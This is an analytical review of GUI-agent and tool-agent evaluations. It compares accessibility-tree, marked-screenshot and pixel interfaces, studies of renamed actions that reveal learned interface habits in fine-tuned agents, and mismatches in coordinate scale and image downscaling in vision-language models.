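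For sliders and other continuous controls, it made almost no difference whether the agent used the tree, marks or pixels. An identifier specifies which slider to move, but the agent still has to work out how far to move it. In one failed run, GPT-5.4 mini had to drag a meter to 42% on a bar only about 100 pixels wide. The model found the right meter immediately, but ran out of steps after a series of drags that moved it from 15% to 28%.

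Failures like this are common. The researchers sorted 8,864 failed runs from five models in the three shared modes by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Setting a continuous value wrongly | 20.2% |
| Losing an open menu, editor or selection | 19.9% |
| Not confirming the change | 11.6% |
| Picking the wrong target or the wrong copy of it | 11.2% |

The true share of failures caused by targeting errors is quite uncertain. By this count, a better way to name targets would address only about one failure in nine. But the sorting program starts from a default cause for each type of control and then looks for evidence in the run, so a slider failure tends to end up under "continuous value". When GPT-5.4 read the failed runs of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite instead, it attributed 31.6% of them to choosing the wrong target. A breakdown by mode would be more useful than the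 total, since GPT-5 mini presumably picks wrong targets much more often with pixels than with the tree.

On 123 tasks, the average pass rate was above 70% with the tree and below 30% with pixels. Only 52 tasks showed the reverse. If the averages cover the six models in the table, at least five models passed each of the 123 tasks with the tree and at most one passed it with pixels. This pattern is unlikely to occur by chance in so many tasks. Individual results do vary between runs, though. When GPT-5 mini repeated 278 tasks with pixels, its total score was the same, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome.

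The two groups together contain 52 tasks, only 6% of the benchmark. On the remaining tasks, the modes differ less sharply or the models disagree. But the 52 tasks are enough to show that the tree isn't always better than the screenshot.

The accessibility tree may also give better results here than on ordinary websites, because most of the pages use three well-known libraries of ready-made controls that supply much of the information the tree needs.

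### The missing combinations

ComponentBench keeps the tasks, the harness and the success check the same, but it never changes only the form of the answer. Arranging the three shared modes by observation and answer shows what is missing:

| What the agent sees | Answers with an identifier | Answers with coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain screenshot | Impossible, nothing to copy | Pixel mode |
| Screenshot and tree | Tree mode | Not tested |
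| Screenshot with marks | Marks mode | Not tested |

Write $S(o, a)$ for the pass rate with observation $o$ and form of answer $a$. The difference between tree mode and pixel mode then splits into two parts:

$$S(\text{tree}, \text{id}) - S(\text{plain}, \text{xy}) = \big[S(\text{tree}, \text{id}) - S(\text{tree}, \text{xy})\big] + \big[S(\text{tree}, \text{xy}) - S(\text{plain}, \text{xy})\big]$$

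The first bracketed term is the effect of changing the answer format, and the second is the effect of removing the text. For GPT-5 mini they total 34.2 points, but $S(\text{tree}, \text{xy})$ is unknown. If it were 80%, 3.1 points would come from having to write coordinates and 31.1 from losing the text. If it were 52%, the two figures would be swapped. The second case looks more likely because GPT-5 mini scored high with marks and no text. But marks also show the agent where the controls are, so this is only a hint.

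The other missing combination, in which the model sees the marked screenshot but answers in coordinates, would help to explain GPT-5.4's result. If GPT-5.4 then scored around 84%, as it did with pixels, its lower score with marks would come from answering with mark numbers, not from the boxes. If it stayed at 77%, the boxes themselves would be the problem.

For a clean result, the tree's text must not include positions from which the agent could calculate the coordinates. It would also help to know whether the agent uses the text or the picture when it has both. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this question and points out that existing benchmarks don't address it.

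No study seems to fill in both missing cells. OSWorld's 2024 experiment fills in one, because its agents answered in coordinates when they had both the screenshot and the tree. Adding the tree while keeping coordinates raised GPT-4V's score by 6.9 points and GPT-4o's by 6.2. But the tree included the position and size of every element, so these gains may come as much from using those numbers to calculate coordinates as from understanding the screen better.

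The same experiment also comes fairly close to changing only the form of the agent's answer. In the marks setting, the agents got a labelled screenshot and the tag, name and text of each element. Unlike in the screenshot-and-tree setting, the text gave each element's index number instead of its position and size, the screenshot had boxes, and the agent answered with an element's number. With marks, GPT-4o lost 6.6 points and GPT-4V lost 0.4, while Gemini gained 2.7 and Claude gained 2.3. Xie and colleagues suspect that marks work less well on a desktop because there are so many elements, such as the cells of a spreadsheet, and because some tasks need a precise point within an element. With scores this low, it's hard to conclude more than that the models didn't all respond in the same way.

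More recent benchmarks leave the same gap. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests administrative work in healthcare, offers either screenshots or an accessibility tree with stable identifiers, so the form of answer changes with the observation. Nica and colleagues also change both together, and they provide 11 actions with identifiers but 18 with coordinates. *ProSoftArena* (2026) uses the same 13 mouse and keyboard actions for screenshots, trees and marks, so like *DSAgentBench* it tests the observation but not the form of answer. *OS-Omni* (2026) supports screenshots, trees and both together, but reports results only for screenshots because the quality of the tree varies too much between platforms and applications.

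The missing experiment wouldn't require much new software. The web agent in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) can already click by element reference or by coordinates in one harness. A researcher could give it the same screenshot and page text in every run and disable one kind of click at a time.

### Newer models with a choice of tools

ComponentBench's main comparison stops at GPT-5.4. ComponentBench also tests Claude Opus 4.6, but only with pixels and on a separate set of 912 harder tasks. The model passed 65.4% of them, but this result can't be used to compare interfaces.

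Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Computer Use*, tested newer models but with a different aim. Their interface, HCU, lets an agent choose among three kinds of tool. The agent can run code and shell commands, act on elements of the accessibility tree by reference, or take screenshots and use the mouse and keyboard.

The models chose different tools on 361 of the original OSWorld tasks. Excluding code and shell commands, GPT-5.4 used the accessibility tools for 80% of its calls, Grok 4.7 for 68% and Gemini 3.8 Flash for 51%. Claude Opus 5.5 used the visual tools (screenshots, mouse and keyboard) for 94%. GPT-5.4, Grok and Gemini often combined the two sets of tools. On about 30% of the tasks where they used the visual tools, they used them only for screenshots and acted by element reference. Claude did this on one of 158 tasks.

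Claude may prefer coordinates because of its training, so its choice doesn't show that it works better with them. After an error, Claude switched to another kind of tool only 2% of the time, compared with 25 to 37% for the other three models. Testing whether it does work better with coordinates would require removing the visual tools and comparing the results.

Wang and colleagues removed tools only from GPT-5.4. Its average score was 65.6% with all the tools, 62.8% without the accessibility tools, and 66.1% without screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The difference between the first and last scores is within the normal variation between runs. These effects are much smaller than the 34-point difference for GPT-5 mini on ComponentBench, but the agent could still use code and the shell, which let it avoid the graphical interface on many tasks. Removing a set of tools removes both a way of seeing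 the screen and a way of acting on it, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the form of answer either.

They also compared HCU with CUA Driver, an existing open-source interface. Both let agents name targets by element or by coordinates. Each model kept the same harness and the same code and shell tools.

| Model | CUA Driver | HCU | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.30% | 65.59% | 3.29 |
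| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.68% | 71.62% | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54.67% | 67.57% | 12.90 |
| Grok 4.7 | 67.90% | 74.71% | 6.81 |

HCU lets an agent send several accessibility actions in one call and wait for a result between them, and it reports what changed on the screen. Gemini's large gain came mainly from tasks where it had run out of steps with CUA Driver. It reached the 100-step limit on 148 tasks with CUA Driver and on 93 with HCU. An interface can therefore change a score by 13 points by letting the agent do more per step, without offering any new way to name a target.

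Some interfaces require more actions from both agents and people, so the same step limit is more restrictive. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) cites an earlier finding that an agent working through a screen reader performed 3.0 times as many actions as one working with the ordinary desktop. Blind and low-vision people using screen readers performed 2.9 times as many as sighted users.

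The newest model in the study, GPT-6 Astra, also did better with HCU on OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 longer tasks. Its score with partial credit rose from 68.82% to 72.37%, and it fully completed one more task (32.4% of tasks, up from 31.5%).

In another experiment in the paper, Wang and colleagues replaced HCU's default GPT-style mouse and keyboard commands with Claude-style ones. They left the accessibility tools, code tools and safety checks unchanged. This comes close to changing only the action interface, although it changes the vocabulary of actions and not how the agent names its target.

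| Model | GPT-style commands | Claude-style commands | Errors per 1,000 calls, GPT-style | Errors per 1,000 calls, Claude-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.59% | 63.56% | 10.4 | 41.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.70% | 72.51% | 92.5 | 48.1 |

The error columns count calls that broke the interface's conventions. Each model made fewer of these errors and scored higher with the style it was used to. Claude's errors with the GPT-style commands included 27 attempts at a triple click, which that command set lacks.

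The differences in score are small, about seven tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for Claude. Each version was run only two or three times, but every run with the familiar style beat every run of the same model with the other style. The change could hardly affect tasks where the model didn't use the visual tools, and Claude used them on only 158 of the 361 tasks and GPT-5.4 on 189. If the whole difference came from those tasks, it would be about 2 percentage points on them for Claude and 4 for GPT-5.4.

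## What renamed actions reveal about trained agents

If a harness renames `click` to `press`, the agent still has the same information and the same actions, and the instructions tell it which word to write. If it then fails, a missing perceptual skill can't be the reason. Such a gap could explain why GPT-5 mini lost 34 points in moving from the accessibility tree to plain screenshots, because it had to find its targets by eye. An agent that fails after a renaming might still be bad at following unfamiliar instructions in general. Testing the same model before its agent training can check this.

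The most detailed experiments with renamed actions use agents that read and write only text. They show what training on one interface can do to a language model, but applying their results to GUI agents is an inference.

### New names in 16 text environments

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents trained to imitate a strong model. Developers fine-tune these agents on trajectories, which are recordings of the strong model working through tasks. They usually test the agents on the same interface used in the recordings, so a high score could mean either that an agent understands what the actions do or that it reproduces familiar strings.

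PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation) renames the actions at test time. It covers 16 environments from the AgentBench and AgentGym collections, including household tasks (ALFWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and science experiments (SciWorld). Each environment has a version with synonyms and a version with meaningless symbols. In AgentGym's WebShop, `search` and `click` become `find` and `press` in the first version and `z1` and `z2` in the second. The prompt still describes what each action does.

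A wrapper between the agent and the environment replaces the action names in everything the agent reads and translates its calls back, so the tasks and the effects of the actions stay the same. If the agent uses an old name, the wrapper rejects the call and returns an error message.

Gu and colleagues define the performance gap as the original score minus the score with new names, so a positive gap is a loss. Their results tables reverse the sign and average the two versions:

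$$\Delta = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2} - s_0$$

Here $s_0$ is the original score, $s_1$ the score with synonyms and $s_2$ the score with symbols. A negative $\Delta$ is a loss, and the figures below follow this convention. These are the scores on AgentBench's version of WebShop:

| Agent | Original | Synonyms | Symbols | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 55.2 | 1.25 | 2.4 | −53.4 |
| AgentLM-14B | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 | −57.4 |
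| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.33 | 0 | −49.0 |
| Agent-FLAN | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0 | −39.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 56.4 | 50.5 | +7.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 | −7.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 | −18.5 |

The first four are open models that other researchers had fine-tuned on AgentBench trajectories. AgentLM-14B scored highest with the original names and almost zero with the new ones, although the synonyms were ordinary words (`query` and `select`).

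GPT-5 mini handled the synonyms well but fell to 1.25 with symbols, a difference that its average change of −18.5 doesn't show. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, it never trained on these trajectories. A near-total collapse can therefore happen without this kind of training, so the AgentLM scores alone don't prove that the trajectories caused the AgentLM models' collapse. The table also has no scores for those models before fine-tuning.

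### The same model before and after training

Gu and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on AgentGym's trajectories and tested each before and after. In ALFWorld, where the agent moves through a house described in text, they renamed 13 actions. For example, `go to` became `navigate to` or `z1`.

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B solved 46% of the tasks with the original names, 47% with synonyms and 52% with symbols, an average change of +3.5 points. After fine-tuning, the figures were 51%, 36.5% and 37.5%, an average change of −14. Subtracting the first change from the second removes whatever difficulty the new names cause for the model anyway:

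$$D = \Delta_{\text{trained}} - \Delta_{\text{untrained}} = -14 - 3.5 = -17.5$$

The table gives the same calculation for all four models, with the two renamed versions averaged.

| Model | Original, before | Renamed, before | Original, after | Renamed, after | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 7.5 | 6.0 | 30.5 | 7.5 | −21.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 22.5 | 26.0 | 46.0 | 22.3 | −27.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 37.0 | −17.5 |
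| Qwen3-14B | 50.5 | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.0 | −11.5 |

The Qwen3-8B comparison is easier to interpret than the Gemma3-4B one because Qwen's original scores before and after fine-tuning are close. Gemma3-4B started at 7.5%, so before fine-tuning it couldn't lose more than 7.5 points, however much it relied on the names. With 200 tasks per version, the standard error of $D$ is around 6 points if the runs are independent. All four models also moved in the same direction.

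Fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's score on tasks with renamed actions from 49.5% to 37%, while raising its score on the original tasks by 5 points. A developer who tested only the original interface would see only the improvement.

In other environments, more of the gain from fine-tuning carried over to the renamed actions. On SciWorld, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score by 26.1 points with the original names and by 10.3 with the new ones, so about 40% of the gain carried over. On AgentGym's version of WebShop, the agent's score rose from 10.8 to 86.4 with the original names and from 13.9 to an average of 82.6 with the new ones, so about 90% carried over.

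So imitation doesn't always produce an agent whose performance collapses when `click` is renamed, even on shopping tasks. The AgentGym models had 3,930 shopping trajectories to learn from, compared with 351 in AgentBench's data. Qwen3 is also much newer than the LLaMA 2 models behind AgentLM. Either difference could explain why the Qwen3 agent coped better.

Gu and colleagues suggest that agents rely on action names when they have to learn many actions from limited data. Renaming the actions lowered scores a lot in SciWorld, which has 26 actions, and only a little in the crafting game TextCraft, which has three. But scores fell most in AgentBench's WebShop, which has only two actions. In Weather, which has 19, Qwen3-8B scored 2.5 points higher after the renaming, though that equals only half a task out of 20.

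The amount of training also matters, but its effect varies by task. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes over AgentBench trajectories. On the database tasks, early training raised the score with the original action names and lowered the scores with renamed actions, though the latter recovered with further training. In a similar experiment on SciWorld, the gap between original and renamed scores remained through all eight passes.

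### Calls under the old names

In some of these failures, the logs show the agent using the old action name even after an error message gave it the new one. In one shopping task, the agent wrote `click[delft]`, and the environment told it to use `press`. The agent then wrote `click[xx-large]`. In ALFWorld, another agent wrote "go to desk 1", received an error telling it to use "navigate to", and then wrote "go to drawer 1".

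Gu and colleagues counted these calls. The table shows the average number per task, first with synonyms and then with symbols.

| Model | ALFWorld, before | ALFWorld, after | SciWorld, before | SciWorld, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.01 / 0.01 | 5.51 / 2.08 | 0.15 / 0.01 | 13.22 / 14.27 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.76 / 1.23 | 0.05 / 0.01 | 8.27 / 11.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.83 / 0.39 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 3.69 / 6.70 |
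| Qwen3-14B | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.28 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 3.90 / 5.31 |

The agents wrote the exact action names from their training data, which the same models almost never did before fine-tuning. This is the most direct evidence of a learned interface constant, because an agent that had only failed to understand the new instructions might write many different invalid calls.

We can't tell from the averages how much of the loss these calls caused. Qwen3-8B made an average of 0.39 old-name calls per task in the symbols version of ALFWorld and lost 13.5 points. The calls could have affected up to 39% of tasks if they were spread out, but only about 4% if they came in loops of ten, which is too few to explain the whole loss. Counting the tasks with at least one such call would narrow down how much of the loss they could explain.

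New names can also disrupt an agent in ways that this count doesn't include. In a database task about Olympic medals, the agent should have run a query first. Instead, it replied with a column heading, "Total", then made up further user questions and answered them.

Agent training isn't the only source of such habits. In SQLGym, an agent must put its database query in a code block labelled `sql`, and PIPE changes the label to `query`. Gemma3-4B used the old label 6.91 times per task before fine-tuning and 0.41 times after. Code blocks labelled `sql` are common online, so the model probably learned the label from ordinary text. An "untrained" model in these comparisons is one without the agent training, so it can still have interface habits.

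### When both names work

Gu and colleagues also let agents choose. The prompt lists the original name and the synonym for every action, and either one works. Suppose that in task $k$ the agent uses original names $a_k$ times and synonyms $b_k$ times. The ratio for that task is $r_k = (a_k + \alpha)/(b_k + \alpha)$, and *Interface Reliance* is the geometric mean of the ratios over all $K$ tasks:

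$$\text{IR} = \left(r_1 \cdot r_2 \cdots r_K\right)^{1/K}$$

The constant $\alpha$, normally 1, avoids division by zero. A ratio of 1 means no overall preference, and a ratio of 3 means the agent uses the original name roughly three times as often as the new one. The researchers run every task twice, swapping the order of the names in the prompt.

The geometric mean prevents a few long tasks from dominating the result. In BabyAI, GPT-3.5 made a single call under the new name in many tasks and 20 calls under the old name in many others. The ratios for these two kinds of task are 0.5 and 21, which have an ordinary average of 10.75 but a geometric mean of about 3.2.

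On SciWorld, fine-tuning raised Interface Reliance from 0.53 to 2.65 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma3-4B. This is consistent with both models' lower scores after the renaming and their calls to the old action names. On ALFWorld, Interface Reliance for Qwen3-8B rose only from 1.00 to 1.42, even though the renaming lowered its score by 14 points.

The highest value, 15.5, comes from AgentLM-13B on AgentBench's version of ALFWorld. There, PIPE renames only the labels `THOUGHT` and `ACTION` that precede the agent's reasoning and its move. The figure therefore measures reliance on an output template rather than on the names of actions. It also depends heavily on the constant $\alpha$, rising to 29.8 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and falling to 8.3 for $\alpha = 2$.

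On AgentBench's WebShop, where the AgentLM models' performance collapsed, Interface Reliance was 1.00 for the 13B model and 0.93 for the 70B model. Values near 1 could mean that the models had no preference when both names were available, or that they made few valid calls, because a task with no valid call under either name also contributes a ratio of $(0 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 1$. The raw call counts would distinguish these explanations.

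### Small effects on Mind2Web

Of the 16 environments, the text version of Mind2Web is the closest to GUI work. PIPE renames `CLICK`, `SELECT` and `TYPE` to `PRESS`, `CHOOSE` and `WRITE`, or to `ZAP`, `ZIG` and `ZUG`.

| Agent | Original | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 7.95 | 8.52 | 7.39 |
| AgentLM-14B | 10.2 | 9.09 | 9.09 |
| AgentLM-70B | 14.8 | 13.1 | 7.39 |
| Agent-FLAN | 8.52 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
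| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 16.5 | 2.27 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Renaming the actions barely changed the scores of most fine-tuned agents. The scores are consistent with a total of 176 items, so AgentLM-14B got two fewer right with either set of new names. AgentLM-70B was the exception, falling from 26 right with the original names to 13 with symbols.

The scores are too low for this result to be reassuring about GUI agents, since an agent that gets one item in ten right can't lose much. GPT-5 mini scored zero under every set of names, which suggests that something else in the set-up made it fail, and GPT-4o mini scored only when the names changed. Tasks in this environment also take about one action each, so a wrong name can't ruin later steps. Interface Reliance isn't available because the environment has no explicit list of actions. We can't tell from these results whether new names affect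 GUI agents.

### New keywords and nameless tools

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider set of changes on one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The agent answers questions about places in Beijing with 12 tools that look up details such as phone numbers, coordinates and ticket prices. One version was trained on recorded solutions and the other by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for correct answers in the right format. The table shows accuracy on 880 test questions at the end of training.

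| Change at test time | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| New keyword in the call format | 31.8% | 81.6% | 92.4% |
| Synonym for a tool's name | 27.2% | 78.5% | 90.3% |
| Random code as a tool's name | 22.4% | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| Error message that redirects to another tool | 23.1% | 57.3% | 89.1% |

The last three rows are averages over three tools, each changed separately.

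Changing the keyword in front of a call's parameters from `args` to `arguments` made almost no difference, although the agents had seen only one version in training. Both words are common in function calls, and the prompt shows the new format. An agent doesn't always come to rely on a feature that never varies in training.

Replacing a name with a code such as `Tool_a2fb` lowered accuracy much more, though the description still explained what the tool did. The imitation agent lost 17 points and the untrained model lost 7, so by the subtraction used for PIPE, training made the agent more dependent on names. But these losses are 21% and 24% of their original accuracy, and by that measure training did not increase the dependence. The untrained model's loss also shows that a descriptive name helps a model choose a tool. A code removes that information, so it tests habit less cleanly than a synonym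 does.

The figures Lv and colleagues report for erased names don't consistently support their claim that the imitation agent becomes more brittle with further training. Between steps 200 and 800, the share of its accuracy that the agent kept rose from 68% to 73% for one tool and from 64% to 83% for another, but fell from 90% to 81% for the third.

Changing a name slightly can lower an agent's accuracy more than rewriting it completely. The imitation agent's accuracy fell to 66.9% when `get_adult_cost_by_name` became `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, but was 78.5% when the name became `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`. When the new name begins like the old one, the agent may finish writing the old name instead.

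The redirection results are better evidence that imitation changed the agent's behavior. An error message said that a tool was unavailable and named a replacement. Lv and colleagues scored how quickly each agent adapted with

$$\text{AES} = e^{-(n_{\text{old}} - 1)}$$

where $n_{\text{old}}$ is the number of invalid attempts with the old tool. An agent that switches after one failure scores 1, and one that repeats the mistake once scores 0.37. For the three tools, the untrained model scored 0.99, 1.00 and 0.72, and the imitation agent scored 0.12, 0.32 and 0.19. The agent trained by reinforcement learning scored at least 0.99 on all three. (The formula can't produce the exact zeros that the paper reports elsewhere, so runs in which the agent never adapts probably count as zero.)

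In a related test, the environment returned a message that a distance calculation now required `mode=3`. The reinforcement-learning agent repeated the call with that value. The imitation agent took the message to mean that one of the two places had become the "main point" and looked up a phone number.

Both agents were trained with the same fixed tool names, but only the one trained by imitation had great trouble with redirection. Reinforcement learning exposed the agent to its own errors, while the recordings used for imitation contained only successful runs. Reinforcement learning also used a learning rate 30 times lower, so it may simply have changed the model less. Lv and colleagues found similar patterns when they retrained both agents with a live driving-distance service in place of one sandbox tool.

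### Habit or missing skill?

No single measurement in these studies separates a learned constant from a missing skill in every case, but four together come fairly close.

| Test | A learned constant predicts | A missing skill predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same swap on the model before agent training | The untrained model loses much less | Both versions struggle |
| Change only names or format | The trained agent loses performance | Performance hardly changes |
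| Inspect the failed calls | Many follow the old format | Most are valid but choose wrongly |
| Give a corrective message or a few examples | Performance largely recovers | Performance stays low |

The comparison with the untrained model works best when both versions start at similar scores, as Qwen3-8B did on ALFWorld. If the untrained model starts near zero, its score can't fall far, and the result of the comparison can depend on whether the researcher measures the drop in points or as a percentage of the starting score, as Lv and colleagues' figures for erased names show.

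Renaming actions is the easiest swap that needs no new skill, but results for synonyms and symbols should stay separate because only synonyms still hint at what an action does. PIPE sometimes removes more than these hints. For example, its symbols version of TextCraft also replaces ordinary words in the instructions, so the agent reads that it must "z3 items in Minecraft".

A researcher could measure how much of a loss comes from old-format calls by running the renamed test twice, first rejecting old names, as PIPE does, and then accepting them without telling the agent. If the score returned to normal in the second run, the agent was still choosing the right actions and only writing them in the old format. If it stayed low, the new instructions had also made the agent's decisions worse.

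If three examples in the new format restore an agent's performance, it must have had the skill already. Failure to recover is less informative, because the agent may lack the skill or its old habit may be too strong for examples to override. The agent that kept writing `click` after an instruction from the environment to write `press` was clearly able to write `press`.

### What GUI studies have tested

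A limited search found no published experiment in which a GUI model trained to write coordinates had to choose marks or copy identifiers on the same tasks. The closest to a renaming is the *Hybrid Computer Use* experiment with GPT-style and Claude-style mouse commands. The unfamiliar style reduced the performance of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 far less than renaming reduced that of the fine-tuned agents on ALFWorld. But these are large general models that were probably trained on many tool formats, so a small model trained on a single GUI tool could respond very differently.

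The comparison of coordinate sources in *D-GARA* doesn't fill this gap, because its phone-trained model never had to name a target in an unfamiliar way. The model either wrote its own coordinates, which it may have learned to do in training, or got them from the app's file.

There is some evidence that agents trained on GUIs can use new actions. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained an agent in simulated apps, then tested it on real interfaces with three actions missing from its training, for waiting, scrolling and typing. The agent got some of these right, along with 64.06% of its clicks. However, the screens and tasks also changed, and the agent didn't have to replace an old format with a new one.

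Recent benchmarks tend to avoid changing a model's action format. *Learn from Move* (2026) runs specialized GUI models with their official action formats and adds tools only where those formats can't express a task. This gives each model a fair chance, but the scores don't measure how it handles a different format. *Trace2World* (2026) trains and tests agents with the same actions and the same 0–999 coordinate grid. If a call doesn't hit anything the agent can use, the environment returns only `NOT_INTERACTIVE`, so an agent using the wrong coordinate scale would learn that it had failed but not why.

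A direct test could use the expense page from earlier, with a numbered box on every control. The researcher would show the marked screenshot to a coordinate-trained model and the model it was built from, and ask each for a mark number. Suppose the trained model writes (500, 694) instead of 7, the number for "Submit". On its usual grid, that point is inside the "Submit" button, so the model found the target but answered in the format it was trained on. If it writes 8, the number for "Cancel", it used the new format but chose the wrong button or misread the label. The harness could record both kinds of error automatically by checking which box contains any point the model writes.

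## Coordinate conventions that models carry with them

A model can locate its target correctly and still miss it because the harness uses a different coordinate scale, as with the agent in the earlier example that wrote (500, 694) for "Submit". GUI models use at least four scales. The table gives the centre of a 1920 × 1080 pixel screen on each.

| Convention | Centre of the screen | Conversion to screen pixels |
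|---|---|---|
| Screen pixels | (960, 540) | None |
| Pixels of an image resized to 1280 by 720 | (640, 360) | Multiply by 1.5 |
| Fractions | (0.5, 0.5) | Multiply by the width and height |
| 0 to 1000 grid | (500, 500) | Divide by 1000, then multiply by the width and height |

The convention can change from one version of a model to the next. Qwen2.5-VL writes absolute pixels, while its successor Qwen3-VL uses a 0 to 1000 grid. If a developer switches to Qwen3-VL without changing the harness, the harness will treat grid coordinates as pixels and the agent will miss most of its targets.

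On the example screen, a harness that reads the grid position (500, 500) as pixels clicks 460 pixels too far left and 40 too high. If it instead reads the pixel position (960, 540) as a grid position, it clicks at (1843, 583), which is 883 pixels too far right.

The size of the error depends on where the target is. For a target $x$ pixels from the left edge of a screen $W$ pixels wide, a harness that reads grid values as pixels misses horizontally by

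$$\Delta x = x\left(\frac{1000}{W} - 1\right)$$

where a negative value means too far left. With $W = 1920$, the click is 24 pixels off for a menu icon at $x = 50$ and 862 pixels off for a button at $x = 1800$. The vertical error is never more than 80 pixels, because the screen's height is close to 1000. An agent with this fault may therefore still hit controls in the top left corner, which makes it look like an agent with poor aim. Plotting the misses against the positions of the targets would show the difference, since ordinary imprecision doesn't grow steadily with distance from that corner.

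### Asking Gemini 4 for pixels

Shi, Gan and Jiang encountered the problem while studying something else in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026). They gave vision-language models a large image and an example of a small symbol, and asked for the centre of every copy. A point counted if it was within half a symbol's size of a copy. One comparison used 34 architectural drawings and 60 mosaics of floor plans, and no graphical interfaces.

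The prompt asked for pixel coordinates. Of Gemini 4's 94 answers for whole images, 14 contained values above 1000, so those must have been in pixels. Most of the others used the 0 to 1000 grid. Shi and colleagues then changed only the prompt's two sentences about coordinates, asking for the 0 to 1000 grid, and got no values above 1000. The table shows recall (the average share of symbols found per image) under each reading.

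| Request | How the answers were read | Drawings | Floor plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | All as pixels | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Pixels | All on the 0 to 1000 grid | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Pixels | As pixels if any value exceeds 1000, otherwise on the grid | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 0 to 1000 grid | On the grid | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The previous model, Gemini 3.8, had a recall of 0.62 on the same drawings. Gemini 4 was clearly better with the grid, but asking it for pixels and using the third reading would have given it a recall of 0.53 and made it look worse than the older model.

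This comes close to a direct observation of a learned interface constant, because the scale the model used is visible in the coordinates and doesn't have to be inferred from a fall in the success rate. The higher recall after a change of two sentences also shows that the model could already find most of the symbols on the drawings. Calls under the old names were similar evidence in the experiments with renamed actions.

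The argument is incomplete, though, because outsiders can't check whether the scale ever varied in Gemini 4's training, and no version from before the model learned to give coordinates exists for comparison. The 14 answers in pixels also show that the model doesn't always follow the habit.

Habit doesn't seem to explain the whole loss either. Even choosing the right scale for every point couldn't raise recall above the sum of the first two rows, which is about 0.65 for the drawings and 0.37 for the floor plans. Asking for grid coordinates gave 0.85 and 0.50. Unless the two sets of runs differed by chance, asking for pixels must have reduced recall in some other way as well. Gemini 4 may have made arithmetic errors converting its positions to pixels, which would be a missing skill, or it may have used the pixels of an image of a different size.

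Gemini receives every image as about 1,090 tokens, whatever its size in pixels, so it can't work out an image's width in pixels from those tokens. If the prompt doesn't state the size, falling back on the 0 to 1000 grid is sensible. But Gemini 3.8, which receives images in the same way, did well in a simpler test. The researchers asked for the position of one black dot in a 1600 by 1000 pixel image, and its answers were within about one pixel on either scale. On the symbol task, it kept to the grid when the prompt asked for pixels, and with its reasoning mode on, it switched scales from one image to the next. A model that can give pixel coordinates on a simple task may therefore not do so reliably on a harder one.

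Like Gemini, Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL answered on the 0 to 1000 grid when the prompt asked for pixels. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were about as accurate as Gemini 3.8 with the single dot on both scales.

The same habit would be harder to notice in a GUI agent, which usually writes one point at a time. The drawings average about 19 symbols each, so one answer is a long list of points, and a single value above 1000 reveals the scale. A click at (500, 500) could be in screen pixels, pixels of a resized image or grid units, and on a crowded page each reading may put the click on a different button.

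### Images that shrink on the way to the model

A model may also answer in pixels, as the prompt asks, but give coordinates for a smaller copy of the screenshot. API providers often shrink large images before the model receives them, and they don't always tell the caller. The model then gives a correct position in the smaller image, but the harness uses the same coordinates on the full-size screen and clicks in the wrong place.

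In *GUI-PRIMITIVES*, Jahin and Parvez (2026) report how often they had to rescale models' answers. On the high-resolution screenshots of ScreenSpot-Pro, where they ran ten models, they had to rescale 1,297 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 1,581 answers (82%) and about 1,500 of GPT-5's. On their own benchmark of 994 instructions that depend on spatial relations, such as "to the right of Save", they had to rescale only 219 of Claude Sonnet's answers.

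They give Anthropic's limit as 1,568 pixels on the long side. A screenshot 3,840 pixels wide would shrink by a factor of about 2.45, so for a button at (3000, 1200) the model should return (1225, 490). If those coordinates aren't scaled back up, the click lands 1,775 pixels too far left.

Jahin and Parvez solved the problem by shrinking every image themselves, to at most 1,500 pixels on the long side, recording the scale factor, and multiplying the model's coordinates by it. The coordinates then refer to an image of known size, as long as the company doesn't shrink it again.

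Their paper illustrates the fault with a 3840 by 2160 screenshot in which the target spans 1774 to 2113 horizontally and 1586 to 1618 vertically. GPT-5 answered (662, 541), which they say fits an image 1024 pixels wide. But scaling the answer up from that width gives about (2483, 2029), well outside the target. A width of about 1300 pixels would put the click inside the target, but a width chosen afterwards to fit a single click doesn't show that the model used it.

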